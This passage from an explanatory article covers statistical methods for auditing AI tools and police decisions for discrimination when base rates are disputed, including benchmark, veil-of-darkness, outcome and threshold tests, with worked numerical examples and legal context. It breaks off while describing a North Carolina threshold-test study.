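# Auditing AI systems for unequal treatment when the true base rates are disputed

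## Why a gap in treatment does not by itself show bias

A behavioural audit tests a system by its inputs and outputs, without relying on the code or on the makers' account of what they intended. The auditor submits cases to the system, or collects cases it has already processed, and compares the results for different groups of people. Regulators, journalists and academics have run such audits on AI systems that score criminal defendants, choose tax returns for examination, deliver job advertisements and screen applicants. Many of these audits report a disparity, meaning that groups receive a particular decision at different rates. Whether the disparity is evidence of bias depends on the base rate, which is the share of each group that truly has the trait or outcome that should decide the case. The parties to a dispute over bias often disagree about the base rate.

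*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces auditing to American civic groups that worked with researchers in the 1940s and 1950s to document race relations. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large in-person audits of the housing market, which found discrimination against Black tenants and homebuyers across the country. In the social sciences an audit is still a field experiment, in which the researcher varies one characteristic and records how real decision-makers respond. In work on algorithms, the term now covers almost any empirical study, including those that only observe outcomes.

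### What an auditor can learn from queries

An auditor outside the organisation often has at most black-box access, which Cen and Alur's *AI Auditing and the Access Question* defines as only the ability to submit inputs of the auditor's choice and observe the outputs. The auditor does not see the training data or the model's internal parameters.

Even so, this is more than an auditor can do with people. Cen and Alur point out that auditing a firm's hiring staff in the same way would mean gathering everyone involved, handing them a stack of applications and watching them decide, and the staff could behave better for the day. The textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice* describes how much work went into one test of people, in which Ayres and Siegelman trained 38 testers to bargain in pairs at about 150 car dealerships. The testers were all aged 28 to 32, wore similar clothes, arrived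 in similar rented cars and memorised answers to likely questions. Black men received final offers about $1,100 higher than white men did. The testers' accents still differed, and it is debatable whether a study should remove that difference or treat accent as part of what race means to a car dealer.

An auditor can submit the same file to an algorithm a thousand times and change one line each time, for example to test whether an applicant would have got the job had she been a man. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* that this gives auditors an answer they cannot reliably get from even an honest manager, because people often do not know why they chose as they did.

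Queries have limits, though. Cen and Alur concede that queries don't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and may not give a person contesting a decision the explanation they need. They also hold that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, which seems too strong. The results match only if the model and settings are the same, and the parties may disagree about the settings. Vecchione and colleagues recall the American Civil Liberties Union's test of Amazon's face recognition product, which wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots. Amazon objected that the testers had used the default 80% confidence threshold instead of the 99% it recommended for public safety work. A judge or recruiter may also overrule the software, so an audit of the software alone covers only what Vecchione and colleagues call a "thin slice"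 of the process.

An auditor cannot learn base rates by querying a system, because a query returns only the system's decision about a person. The auditor also needs records of what real people went on to do, and usually depends on the audited organisation to supply them. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) used different grades of data to simulate audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. They found that common privacy measures, such as trimming and anonymising individual records, could sharply increase the error in even simple comparisons between groups.

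### The same flags under two base rates

Suppose a benefits agency uses a tool to flag people for fraud checks. The tool flags 200 of the 1,000 people in group A and 100 of the 1,000 people in group B.

If 10% of each group are committing fraud, the tool flags twice as many people in A as in B although each group contains 100 true cases. If the true rates are 20% in A and 10% in B, there are 200 true cases in A and 100 in B, and the flags are proportional to the true cases. A benchmark test compares decision rates between groups, with or without adjustment for other traits. In this second situation, it shows no excess once the auditor adjusts for the base rates. The tool's outputs are the same in both situations, so no number of further queries could show the auditor which one is real.

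The arithmetic generalises:

excess = (flag rate in A ÷ flag rate in B) ÷ (base rate in A ÷ base rate in B)

With equal base rates the excess is 2 ÷ 1 = 2, and with base rates of 20% and 10% it is 2 ÷ 2 = 1. The excess is always 1 when the base-rate ratio equals the flag-rate ratio. An auditor can therefore report, without choosing a base rate, that the tool over-flags A unless fraud is at least twice as common in A as in B. This result is modest, but people who disagree about the base rate can both accept it. The remaining question is whether a ratio of 2 is believable. If the highest seriously defended ratio is 1.5, the excess is still 1.33 and the tool over-flags A. If serious estimates run from 1.5 to 2.5, the excess runs from 1.33 down to 0.8, and the audit has not settled which group the tool over-flags.

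Statistical parity, as Cen and Alur write it, requires the difference between two groups' selection rates to stay within some tolerance. The agency's tool has a gap of ten percentage points, so it fails at a tolerance of five, whatever the true rates of fraud. This test may be enough for someone who believes that the groups are alike, or that they should be selected at equal rates regardless, but failing it is incomplete evidence of biased decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that in hiring, a gap in outcomes could come from the screening rule or from real average differences between the groups, which may themselves result from worse schools or other disadvantages outside the employer's process.

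When nobody knows the base rates, the result of an audit can depend on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur distinguish audits in which a system is presumed compliant until the evidence shows otherwise from audits in which it is presumed noncompliant. In the fraud example, the auditor must show that the base-rate ratio is below 2 if the system is presumed compliant, while the agency must show that it is 2 or more if the system is presumed noncompliant. If neither can establish the ratio, the side with the burden of proof loses.

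An auditor computes the excess from totals, so it also cannot show whom the tool flagged wrongly. With base rates still at 20% and 10%, the 200 people flagged in A might be the 200 fraudsters or 200 honest people, and the excess would be 1 either way. If half the flags in each group are right, the tool has flagged 100 of the 800 honest people in A (12.5%) and 50 of the 900 honest people in B (5.6%). An honest member of A is then more than twice as likely to be flagged as an honest member of B, although the excess is exactly 1 and a flag is equally reliable in both groups. The outcome test, best known from studies of police searches, is a separate method that checks how often flags prove right.

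### How a base rate comes to be disputed

People sometimes disagree about the comparison population, the people against whom a group's share of decisions should be measured. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that the cannery jobs went mostly to nonwhite workers and the other jobs mostly to white ones. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the US Justice Department, an appeals court had accepted that contrast as enough to start a case, but the Supreme Court rejected it. Many cannery workers might not have wanted the other jobs or been trained for them, so they were not obviously the right people to compare with those who held them. The choice of comparison population can make a gap disappear. Suppose the 1,000 people in each group of the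 fraud example are residents, of whom 500 in A and 250 in B claim benefits. The 200 people flagged in A and the 100 flagged in B are 20% and 10% of residents, but 40% of claimants in both groups.

In other disputes, everyone accepts the population but not the label, the recorded outcome that stands in for the true one. Kleinberg and colleagues mention predicting future crime from past arrests, which may reflect past discrimination as well as past crime. Suppose that 10% of each group commit fraud, but investigators catch every fraudster in A and only half of those in B. The records show fraud rates of 10% and 5%, a ratio of 2. Measured against that ratio, the tool has no excess, but its true excess is 2 because the two groups commit fraud at the same rate. The uneven enforcement hides this excess, and collecting more records of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting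 it.

The third difficulty is that outcomes may be missing for people who were not selected, a problem researchers call selective labels. If the agency investigates only the 300 people the tool flags, it doesn't learn whether the other 1,700 committed fraud. Suppose it finds that half the flagged people in each group committed fraud, 100 in A and 50 in B. The fraud rate in A could then be anywhere from 10% to 90%, depending on the 800 people nobody checked, and the rate in B anywhere from 5% to 95%. The excess could therefore be anywhere from about 0.11 to 19. The ends of that range are implausible, but narrowing it requires either an assumption about the unchecked people or new evidence about them.

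### Three questions with different answers

Auditors also differ in what they mean by unequal treatment. One meaning is the direct effect of a signal of group membership on the output, which the auditor measures by changing the signal and holding everything else in the file fixed. *Testing discrimination in practice* interprets most audit studies this way, as tests of "blindness". The signal is rarely group membership itself. Audits of language models often swap the name on a résumé, and *What's in a Name?* (2024), one such audit, states that the design identifies the effect of names and not of race.

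Total disparity, by contrast, is any difference in treatment between equally qualified members of two groups, whatever its source. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025), in *Systemic Discrimination*, divide it into a direct part and a systemic part, which arises from group differences in other characteristics among people with the same qualification. They observe that economists have often measured only the direct part. In their example, discriminatory policing leaves one group with more criminal records, and an employer who applies a race-neutral rule about records then turns away applicants as well qualified as those hired. *Treatment effects without multicollinearity?* (2024) applies these definitions to earnings and estimates a direct penalty for Black people of $2,230 a year and a total penalty of $3,740. The accuracy of such estimates depends on how well researchers measure qualification, which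 they cannot observe directly.

The remaining question is whether the system acts at the same level of estimated risk or merit in each group. Three versions of the fraud tool show how much the answer can vary, even when each version flags 200 people in A and 100 in B.

| Version of the tool | Fraud rates (A, B) | Excess | Direct effect | Total disparity | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
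| Flags anyone with a tip-off on file | 10%, 10% | 2 | None | Against A | Could be the same |
| Requires two tip-offs in A, one in B | 20%, 10% | 1 | Against B | None | Could be the same |
| Uses separate risk cutoffs | 20%, 10% | 1 | Against B | Against A | Stricter on B |

In the tip-off version, every fraudster in both groups has a tip-off on file, but informants have also reported 100 honest people in A. The tool does not use the group marker, so changing it on a file alters nothing. Yet the tool flags 100 of the 900 honest people in A and none in B. If tip-offs are the agency's only information, a person in A with a tip-off has a 50% chance of being a fraudster and a person in B with one is certain to be, so checking anyone above 40% risk in either group would produce the same flags.

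The version of the tool that requires two tip-offs in A but only one in B corrects for over-reporting in A. All 200 fraudsters in A have at least two tip-offs and 100 honest people there have one, while each of the 100 fraudsters in B has exactly one, so the tool makes no mistakes. An auditor who relabelled the files from A as B would still report a direct effect, because the 100 honest people with one tip-off would now be flagged. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the same possibility in college admissions. If teachers write weaker letters for one racial group, only an algorithm with access to race can detect the pattern and adjust for it.

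With separate cutoffs, the audit questions can have conflicting answers. Suppose that the tool estimates risk accurately, that 200 people in A have a 60% risk and 200 have a 40% risk, and that 100 people in B have a 30% risk and 350 have a 20% risk. Everyone else has no risk. The tool flags only the 60% group in A and the 30% group in B. Its threshold is harsher on B, because it flags people in B at 30% risk but does not flag people in A at 40%. But it catches 60% of the fraudsters in A and 30% of those in B, and flags 10% of honest people in A and 7.8% in B, so the total disparity is against A. Both findings are correct, which is why *Testing discrimination in practice* warns that no single criterion is both necessary and sufficient for fairness, and that passing a test does not certify a system as fair.

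### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact, and these categories do not correspond exactly to the audit questions. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. It covers both openly discriminatory rules and neutral-looking rules adopted to disadvantage a group. Disparate impact means that a practice neutral on its face disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever its author intended. An employer can still lawfully use such a practice if it shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, unless the complainant identifies an equally effective alternative with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

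A true base rate is not a legal defence to disparate treatment. Kleinberg and colleagues explain that an employer may not penalise women on the grounds that women leave the workforce more often than men, even if convincing statistics show that they do. If the group marker were race, the version of the fraud tool that makes no mistakes could therefore be the legally riskier one, because it uses the marker openly.

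Disputes over base rates and comparison populations matter in disparate-impact claims. The Supreme Court recognised the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where the employer required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test, neither significantly related to job performance. The doctrine's future is uncertain. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional, arguing that they allow liability for unequal effects alone and push employers towards decisions based on race. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend the statute or end private and state-law claims. Law360's *Employment Authority* has since reported that a disparate-impact case is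 headed to the Supreme Court. On the Justice Department's reading, a complainant must show that the specific practice, and not some outside factor, caused the gap, which a comparison of flag rates cannot show even when the base rates are settled.

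## Traffic stops: who was at risk of being stopped

*Testing for Racial Profiling in Traffic Stops* (Grogger and Ridgeway, 2006) reports that by the mid-2000s at least 26 American states required police to record the race of every driver they stopped. These records cover the drivers police stopped but not those they could have stopped, and a benchmark test needs both. In Oakland, California, an early analysis found that Black people made up 35% of residents and 56% of the drivers police stopped. These figures seemed to support motorists' earlier complaints of racial profiling, but only if residents were the right comparison population.

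### Residents, drivers or speeders

In a hypothetical city, a group makes up 30% of the drivers police stop, 20% of residents, 25% of drivers on the road and 30% of drivers who speed. The excess for each comparison population is the odds that a stopped driver belongs to the group (30 to 70) divided by the odds that a member of that population does.

| Comparison population | Group's share | Excess |
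|---|---|---|
| Residents | 20% | 1.71 |
| Drivers on the road | 25% | 1.29 |
| Speeders | 30% | 1 |

Police stop the group's residents 1.71 times as often as other residents, but they stop its speeders exactly as often as other speeders. Both comparisons are correct, but the first covers all residents and the second covers only speeders.

Criminologists tried many populations as estimates of who was at risk of being stopped, and Grogger and Ridgeway list the problems with them. Residents differ from drivers because car ownership and travel vary by race and because some drivers come from out of town. Driving licence records don't account for differences in travel or for out-of-town drivers. The not-at-fault drivers in road accidents are a reasonable sample of who is on the road, but not of who drives badly. Some researchers posted observers at the roadside, which took about 800 hours of work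 by one estimate, and the observers had a few seconds to judge each driver's race.

The racial mix of speeders depends on the cutoff used to define speeding. One survey on the New Jersey Turnpike found that virtually all drivers of every race exceeded the limit by at least five miles an hour, so speeders by that definition had the same racial mix as drivers overall. A later study of the same stretch found that Black drivers were more likely than others to exceed 80. The relevant cutoff is the speed at which officers actually pull people over. The law does not set that speed, since the Supreme Court has upheld stops for even trivial violations. Drivers also differ in how often they pass a patrol car. Police say they send patrols where residents call for help, which often means more patrols in minority neighbourhoods, and an analyst has to decide whether to adjust for that.

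### What a benchmark assumes

Weinberger (2023), in *The Insufficiency of Statistics for Detecting Racial Discrimination by Police*, argues that a benchmark supports a claim of discrimination only if the analyst also commits to an account of what causes what, so choosing a benchmark is not a statistical decision.

Weinberger takes an example from Neil and Winship, two earlier critics of benchmark tests. A population contains 100,000 Black and 100,000 white people, of whom 15,000 and 10,000 are criminals. Police stop 10,000 Black people and 5,000 white people. The stop ratio is 2 and the crime ratio is 1.5. Dividing the first by the second gives an excess of 1.33, which looks like discrimination. But the same number of stops would result if police stopped people only in public spaces, 40,000 Black people and 20,000 white people used those spaces, and officers stopped a quarter of the users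 regardless of race.

Neil and Winship conclude that the crime benchmark has the wrong denominator. Weinberger objects that the figures don't establish users of public space as the right one, because the same data fit two possible histories. In the first, race is merely correlated with using public space, so the analyst should adjust for use of public space, and the excess disappears. In the second, race affected where families could get mortgages, and Black families ended up in neighbourhoods where people spend more time in public. Using public space is then one of the ways race leads to a stop, and an analyst who adjusts for it measures only the direct effect of race on the decision to stop. Without that adjustment, the estimate also includes the effect of race through housing.

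Adjustment can also produce a gap when the overall rates are equal. Suppose police stop 180 of 1,000 people in each of two groups. Group A has 750 people in a quiet district, where police stop 12% of them, and 250 in a busy one, where police stop 36%. Group B has 600 people in the quiet district, where police stop 10% of them, and 400 in the busy one, where police stop 30%. The citywide rates are equal, but A's rate is a fifth higher than B's in each district. Statisticians call this disagreement between overall and subgroup rates Simpson's paradox.

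Weinberger concludes that benchmark statistics alone are not even weak evidence of discrimination. In practice, though, hardly anyone reads such figures without some belief about how police work. For someone who believes that officers see both groups equally often, an excess of 1.33 is some evidence of discrimination. It is useful to require analysts to state this belief so that opponents can dispute it.

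An American defendant who alleges discriminatory policing must show that police treated similar people of another race differently before the court will order the prosecution to hand over evidence. Without knowing how police choose whom to stop, the defendant cannot say who counts as similar. Weinberger suggests letting the defendant propose a causal account, which the court would accept unless the prosecution offered its own and disclosed some of the selection criteria. An outside auditor of a secret fraud score is in much the same position as the defendant.

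### The veil of darkness

Grogger and Ridgeway proposed a test that needs no outside estimate of the population at risk. Officers are less able to see a driver's race after dark. If they use race in deciding whom to stop, a group they target should make up a larger share of stops in daylight than in darkness.

A plain comparison of day with night would fail, because working hours vary by race and different people are on the road at noon and at midnight. Grogger and Ridgeway therefore keep only stops between about 5 and 9 p.m., hours that are light in summer and dark in winter, and compare stops made at the same clock time. The estimate is a ratio:

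(odds that a stopped driver is Black in daylight) ÷ (odds that a stopped driver is Black in darkness)

Each of these odds is the odds that a driver at risk of a stop is Black, multiplied by the excess, meaning how much more readily officers stop a Black driver than another driver at equal risk. If the drivers at risk are the same in daylight and darkness, their odds cancel, and the ratio is the excess in daylight divided by the excess in darkness, which can be calculated without knowing the base rate. Suppose that 30% of speeders are Black, and that officers stop them 1.5 times as readily as other speeders in daylight, when race is visible, and equally readily in darkness, when it is not. Black drivers will make up 39% of stops in daylight and 30% in darkness, and the ratio will be 1.5.

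Ridgeway and Riley (2004), in *Assessing Racial Profiling More Credibly*, applied the idea to 7,607 stops that Oakland police recorded between June and December 2003. They compared the hour before sunset with the hour after it, too short a time for the drivers on the road to change much. They included only moving violations, because darkness affects whether an officer notices other violations, such as a broken headlight. Black drivers made up 50% of stops in daylight and 54% in darkness, an odds ratio of 0.85. Profiling would produce the opposite pattern, but the difference was not statistically significant. Comparing stops by clock time gave essentially the same result.

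Monitors estimated that Oakland officers had failed to report as many as 70% of stops in the early phases of the study. Grogger and Ridgeway argue that the test can still work even if officers left out stops of one race more than another. The effect of the missing stops also cancels out, as long as any racial difference in reporting was the same in daylight and darkness.

Nationally, the result was the opposite. Pierson and colleagues (2020), at Stanford University, assembled 95 million records of traffic stops. Ankney reports in *5-Year Study Shows Police Stop Black Drivers Less Often at Night* that they found Black people much less likely to be stopped after sunset. More precisely, because the test compares shares of stops, it found that Black drivers made up a smaller share after dark, which is the pattern profiling would produce. The test does not measure any particular driver's risk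 of being stopped, and a pattern in the national average can be absent in cities like Oakland.

Street lighting weakens the test because it lets officers see drivers' race at night. Suppose officers stop Black drivers twice as readily when they recognise their race. If officers recognise every driver's race in daylight and nobody's in darkness, the day-to-night ratio is 2. If street lamps let them recognise half the drivers' race after dark, the excess at night is 1.5 and the ratio falls to 1.33. If they see race equally well at all hours, the ratio is 1 however much they profile. Worden, McLean and Wheeler (2012), in *Testing for Racial Profiling With the Veil-of-Darkness Method*, assume only that darkness impairs officers' view, and call the night-time benchmark "presumptively more race-neutral". In Syracuse, New York, they also compared specialised units, which was sensible because profiling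 by one unit can be hidden in a department-wide average.

Drivers may also behave differently in daylight. Kalinowski, Ross and Ross (2017) discuss two cities where minority drivers made up a larger share of stops in darkness, although both police departments had faced substantial criticism for discriminating against them. Taken literally, those results mean that police favoured minority drivers, but they could also arise if people who expect profiling drive more carefully when officers can see them. If officers are 1.5 times as ready to stop a group in daylight, and caution cuts the group's daylight speeding by a third, the two effects cancel and the ratio is 1.

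Where the assumptions hold, a ratio above 1 means only that what officers can see of drivers changes the racial mix of stops. *Testing discrimination in practice* separates experiments that change a person's apparent race from those that blind the decision-maker, and darkness does the second. The test does not show whether officers react to skin colour, clothing or the state of the car. It also cannot detect a decision to send too many patrols into Black neighbourhoods if the patrols are the same in light and dark, because their effect then cancels out of the ratio.

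### Measuring speed from drivers' phones

It is much easier to work out who was at risk of being stopped if researchers can record how people drive. In *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding*, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) used location data from 222,838 drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft in Florida, sent by the drivers' phones every ten seconds. The data cover 2017 to 2020, according to Beckwith's *Rideshare data reveal discriminatory policing for speeding in Florida*.

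The researchers calculated speed from the distance between consecutive readings and matched the drivers to state records of speeding citations. To identify the reading that led to each citation, they looked at the minutes before the stop and preferred readings on a road with the speed limit the officer had written down, then the fastest, then the nearest in time. The analysis covered 19,356,683 readings, including those from drivers whom police had not stopped.

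Compared with a white driver travelling at the same speed, a minority driver was 24 to 33% more likely to receive a citation and paid 23 to 34% more in fines. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025) reports similar base rates, with no discernible difference between the groups in speeding. In absolute terms the gap is small, at most about one extra citation in 28 years of full-time driving, partly because the driver was not speeding in 85% of the readings, so police had no grounds for a ticket.

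This is stronger evidence than the veil of darkness can give, because the researchers measured the conduct that is supposed to justify the citation. They did not measure everything an officer might notice, such as tailgating or careless lane changes. The outcome is a citation, so a driver who was stopped but only warned counts as uncited. A model predicted race from profile photographs, names, home locations and device data, and its errors would tend to shrink the measured gap between groups. Lyft drivers have a professional reason to drive safely. The researchers compared drivers in the same place at the same time, so the comparison leaves out any bias in where police patrol.

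The researchers go further and suggest that animus against minorities causes the gap, since they found no evidence that accident or reoffence rates could explain it. This inference is weaker because data on speed cannot distinguish animus from other motives. An officer might also ticket minority drivers in the belief that they are less likely to contest it, or stop them in the hope of finding drugs.

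### Records that begin with a stop

Most researchers have no phone data and work from police files. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the Lyft researchers explain that if officers stop minority drivers at any speed but only the worst offenders among white drivers, the two groups of stopped drivers are not comparable. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) works out how this biases studies of later decisions, such as whether to use force.

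In a hypothetical example, officers meet 100 minority civilians and 100 white civilians. In each group, 20 encounters are serious and 80 are minor.

| | Minority civilians | White civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Stops in serious encounters | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Stops in minor encounters | 30 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Uses of force in serious stops | 12 | 10 |
| Uses of force in minor stops | 3 | 0 |
| Force per recorded stop | 30% | 50% |

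If the 50 minority civilians whom officers stopped had been white, officers would have stopped only 20 of them and used force on 10, not 15. The records hide this bias because the other 30 stops were minor and lower the average rate of force against minority civilians, which makes officers appear gentler with them than with white civilians.

Knox and colleagues correct the recorded gap by adding the share of minority stops that would not have happened to a white civilian, multiplied by the rate of force in white stops. Here the recorded gap is −20 percentage points and the correction is 60% of 50%, or 30 points. The true effect is therefore +10 points, or 5 of the 50 people.

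They applied this to roughly five million pedestrian stops in New York between 2003 and 2013, which the economist Roland Fryer had already analysed. The usual method implied that 10% of the uses of force against Black and Hispanic civilians would not have occurred if those civilians had been white, while the corrected method implied 39%.

The difference between the two figures depends on the share of stops that were racially discriminatory, which is not in the records. Knox and colleagues used a share of 32%, calculated from an earlier study that compared stops with past arrests. A second calculation, from how often stops produced evidence of the suspected crime, gave at least 34%. They acknowledge that the share could be anything from zero to just under 100% based on the stop records alone. The correction is proportional to this share, so a share of 16% would lower the 39% to about 25%.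 The method also assumes that officers never stop a white civilian in a situation where they would not stop a minority civilian, and that they encounter both groups in comparable circumstances after adjusting for what the records contain. The 39% estimate is therefore conditional on the chosen share and these assumptions, though the direction of the error in the usual method is much more certain than its size.

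### Decisions made from a file

Whether Knox and colleagues' argument undermines a study that starts from police records depends on who makes the later decision and what that person knows, according to *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020). The paper's example is a prosecutor who reads the arresting officer's report and decides whether to bring charges. The officer's view of the suspect's race may have influenced the arrest, but the prosecutor learned the suspect's race only after the arrest. A researcher can therefore ask whether the prosecutor would have charged the same arrested people if the file had described them as white.

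To answer the question, the researcher must be able to adjust for everything that influenced the prosecutor and differed between the groups, and each kind of case must include suspects of both races. In the invented table, officers used force in 60% of serious stops of minority people and 50% of serious stops of white people. Comparing these rates correctly measures how officers treat people once a serious stop has begun. The table has no minor stops of white people, so the same comparison can't be made for minor stops.

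Gaebler and colleagues simulated biased arrests followed by biased charging. When the analyst had the officer's report, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true charging bias 94 to 96% of the time, however biased the arrests were. Without the report, the intervals contained the true bias 1 to 30% of the time.

They then studied felony arrests in a large American county from 2013 to 2019, of which 25,918 involved Black or white suspects. Prosecutors charged 51% of the Black suspects and 50% of the white ones. After adjustment, the charging rate for Black suspects was 0.8 percentage points lower, with a confidence interval from 1.8 points lower to 0.2 points higher. The data lacked some of the information prosecutors use, such as forensic evidence. Even a perfect estimate would cover only the charging decision. If officers had exaggerated their reports about Black suspects, a prosecutor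 who took every report at face value would still appear to treat the two groups equally.

The two groups disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Knox and colleagues mainly want to know how much force civilians suffered because of race, including force that followed stops a white person would have escaped. Gaebler and colleagues want to measure the effect of race on the second decision alone. Knox and colleagues think this is hopeless for police force, because an officer's suspicion affects both the stop and the force and is rarely recorded reliably. Gaebler and colleagues agree that use of force, where one officer makes both decisions, is a hard case. Isolating the second decision depends on whether the researcher can obtain a record of the reasons for it.

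### Logs that contain only flagged cases

Everything that influences a model's score is usually observable, because the model uses only its inputs. If a model scores arrested people, an auditor who holds all its inputs can measure the direct effect of a group marker on the score, even if biased policing determined who was in the file. Gaebler and colleagues can only approximate such complete information for prosecutors' decisions.

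The problem arises when the AI system makes the first decision and the log begins after it. A fraud tool may record only the claims it flags, a moderation system only the posts it sends to human reviewers, and a hiring screen only the applicants it passes to a recruiter. An audit of the reviewers' or recruiters' decisions then has the same defect as a study of police stops.

The benefits agency's tool flags anyone with a tip-off on file. Fraud is equally common in both groups, but the tool flags 100 fraudsters and 100 honest people in A, and 100 fraudsters and no honest people in B. If investigators penalise every flagged fraudster and, by mistake, 20 of the honest people, the log will show penalties for 60% of flagged people in A and 100% in B. The investigators will seem lenient towards A, even though everyone they wrongly penalised was in A.

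Knox and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, researchers can estimate the overall effect of race with just two more numbers, the total number of people in each group whom officers encountered, whether or not they stopped them. Where circumstances differ, researchers need those counts for each kind of encounter. The agency's equivalent is the number of people in each group whom the tool assessed. With 1,000 people in each group, the penalty rates become 12% in A and 10% in B, and the two-point gap corresponds to the 20 honest people. The agency could produce those totals without keeping the unflagged files, but it would have to record each person's group before the tool discarded the case.

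## Police searches: judging decisions by how often they prove right

After officers stop a driver, they may decide to search the car. The comparison population is the drivers they stopped, which is fairly clear because the stop records list them. The dispute is over how many drivers in each group carry drugs, weapons or other contraband.

The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test as a way around such disputes. It compares how often decisions prove right in each group. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) explains the reasoning, which Becker first applied to lending. Even if one group is less creditworthy on average, a bank that holds everyone to the same standard should find that the borrowers it accepts repay equally often in both groups. If minority borrowers repay more often, the bank has probably been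 accepting only exceptionally good minority applicants. For searches, the test is read the other way, because a search is a burden rather than a benefit. If searches of Black drivers find contraband less often than searches of white drivers, officers have probably been searching Black drivers on weaker suspicion.

The hit rate is the share of searches that find contraband. An auditor can calculate it from search records without knowing what unsearched drivers were carrying, so comparing hit rates between groups seems to make the base rate irrelevant. If one group carries contraband twice as often, officers have reason to search it more often, but searches of either group should still be equally likely to succeed.

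### The average search and the marginal search

Hit rates can differ even when officers treat everyone alike. In an example from Simoiu and colleagues, white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance, and officers can easily tell the high-risk drivers from the low-risk ones. Officers search everyone whose chance is at least 10%. The hit rate is 75% for white drivers and 50% for Black drivers, so the outcome test points to discrimination against Black drivers even though officers apply the same threshold to both groups.

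Becker's argument holds for marginal drivers, who are only just suspicious enough for officers to search. If officers use a lower threshold for one group, its marginal drivers carry contraband less often. But the hit rate is an average over everyone officers searched, including people far above the threshold, so it depends on how risk is distributed within each group. Researchers call this problem inframarginality. An auditor who wants to avoid arguing about base rates therefore needs even more detailed information, the distribution of risk among the people above the threshold.

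Comparing search rates as well does not always help. Simoiu and colleagues constructed two situations that would produce identical records. In both, officers search 71% of red drivers and find contraband in 39% of those searches, and they search 64% of blue drivers and find contraband in 44% of those searches.

| | Threshold for red drivers | Threshold for blue drivers | Lower standard of suspicion for |
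|---|---|---|---|
| First situation | 30% | 35% | Red drivers |
| Second situation | 30% | 25% | Blue drivers |

In the second situation, guilty and innocent drivers are easier to tell apart in the blue group. Officers can rule out more blue drivers, which lowers the search rate, and the guilty ones stand out, which raises the hit rate. Groups could easily differ in this way. For example, innocent members of a minority who expect discrimination may act as nervously as guilty ones, or one group may be better at hiding contraband.

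### If drivers respond to the police

Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, argued that inframarginality disappears if drivers take the risk of a search into account. They studied Interstate 95 in Maryland, where Black people made up 18% of motorists but 80% of those state police searched between January 1995 and September 1996.

In their model, an officer wants to find contraband but pays a cost *t* for each search, measured as a fraction of the value of a find. A prejudiced officer has a lower *t* for one race. A driver who carries contraband gains *u* if officers don't search the car and loses *j* if they do. If officers search with probability γ, the driver's average gain from carrying is:

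(1 − γ)*u* − γ*j*

If drivers of one type, such as those with tinted windows, carry contraband with a probability above *t*, every search of them is worth making, so officers search them all, and carrying stops being worthwhile. If the probability is below *t*, officers never search them, and they all start carrying. Officers and drivers are in equilibrium only when drivers of each type carry contraband with probability *t* and officers search them with probability *u* ÷ (*u* + *j*), so that drivers gain nothing on average by carrying. Every driver is then marginal, and the hit rate equals the threshold.

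In this equilibrium, unprejudiced officers may still search one race more often if its members gain more from carrying contraband or lose less when caught. Knowles and colleagues call this statistical discrimination, and their test does not count it as prejudice, so equal hit rates would not show that officers had ignored race. American law generally forbids officers from using race to decide whom to search, even if it makes their searches more efficient.

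The Maryland data covered nearly 1,600 searches. Police found drugs in 34% of searches of Black drivers and 32% of searches of white drivers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowles and colleagues concluded that the data were consistent with no prejudice against Black motorists. The hit rate for Hispanic drivers was only 11%, which by the same reasoning points to prejudice against them. The state had begun keeping these records to settle a lawsuit over racial profiling, so the data do not show how officers behaved before their searches were monitored.

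Critics have mostly attacked the equilibrium, which requires drivers to know exactly how likely officers are to search them and to respond rationally. Dharmapala and Ross (2003) point out that police often never see potential offenders. Officers who rarely encounter a type of driver may be unable to deter those drivers even by searching every one they meet, so such drivers can remain far above the threshold. Dharmapala and Ross found that, when they allowed for this and for two levels of offence, the same Maryland data were consistent with either prejudice against Black men or no prejudice.

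In *Using Hit Rate Tests to Test for Racial Bias in Law Enforcement*, Persico and Todd defended the approach by extending it to officers with different levels of prejudice and to drivers who change their appearance to avoid a search. But the original model also implies that hit rates should be equal across every characteristic officers can see. That is hard to reconcile with the North Carolina records that Simoiu and colleagues studied, in which searches that began because an officer saw suspected contraband succeeded 52% of the time, far more often than searches made for other reasons.

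### Estimating the thresholds

Simoiu and colleagues tried to estimate the thresholds directly with the threshold test. They assume that an officer sums up everything visible at a stop as a probability that the driver has contraband. Across stops, these probabilities follow a beta distribution (a bell-like or skewed curve), with a separate average and spread for each race in each department. They also assume that officers search if the probability exceeds the threshold for that race and department.

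Each combination of race and department has three unknowns (the average, the spread and the threshold), but the records provide only two numbers, the search rate and the hit rate. The researchers therefore assume that each average and each spread combines an effect of race that is the same in every department with an effect of the department that is the same for every race. With four racial groups and 100 departments, this leaves 606 unknowns to estimate from 800 observed rates. The model also pulls estimates for departments with little data towards the general pattern.

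They applied the test to 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014.

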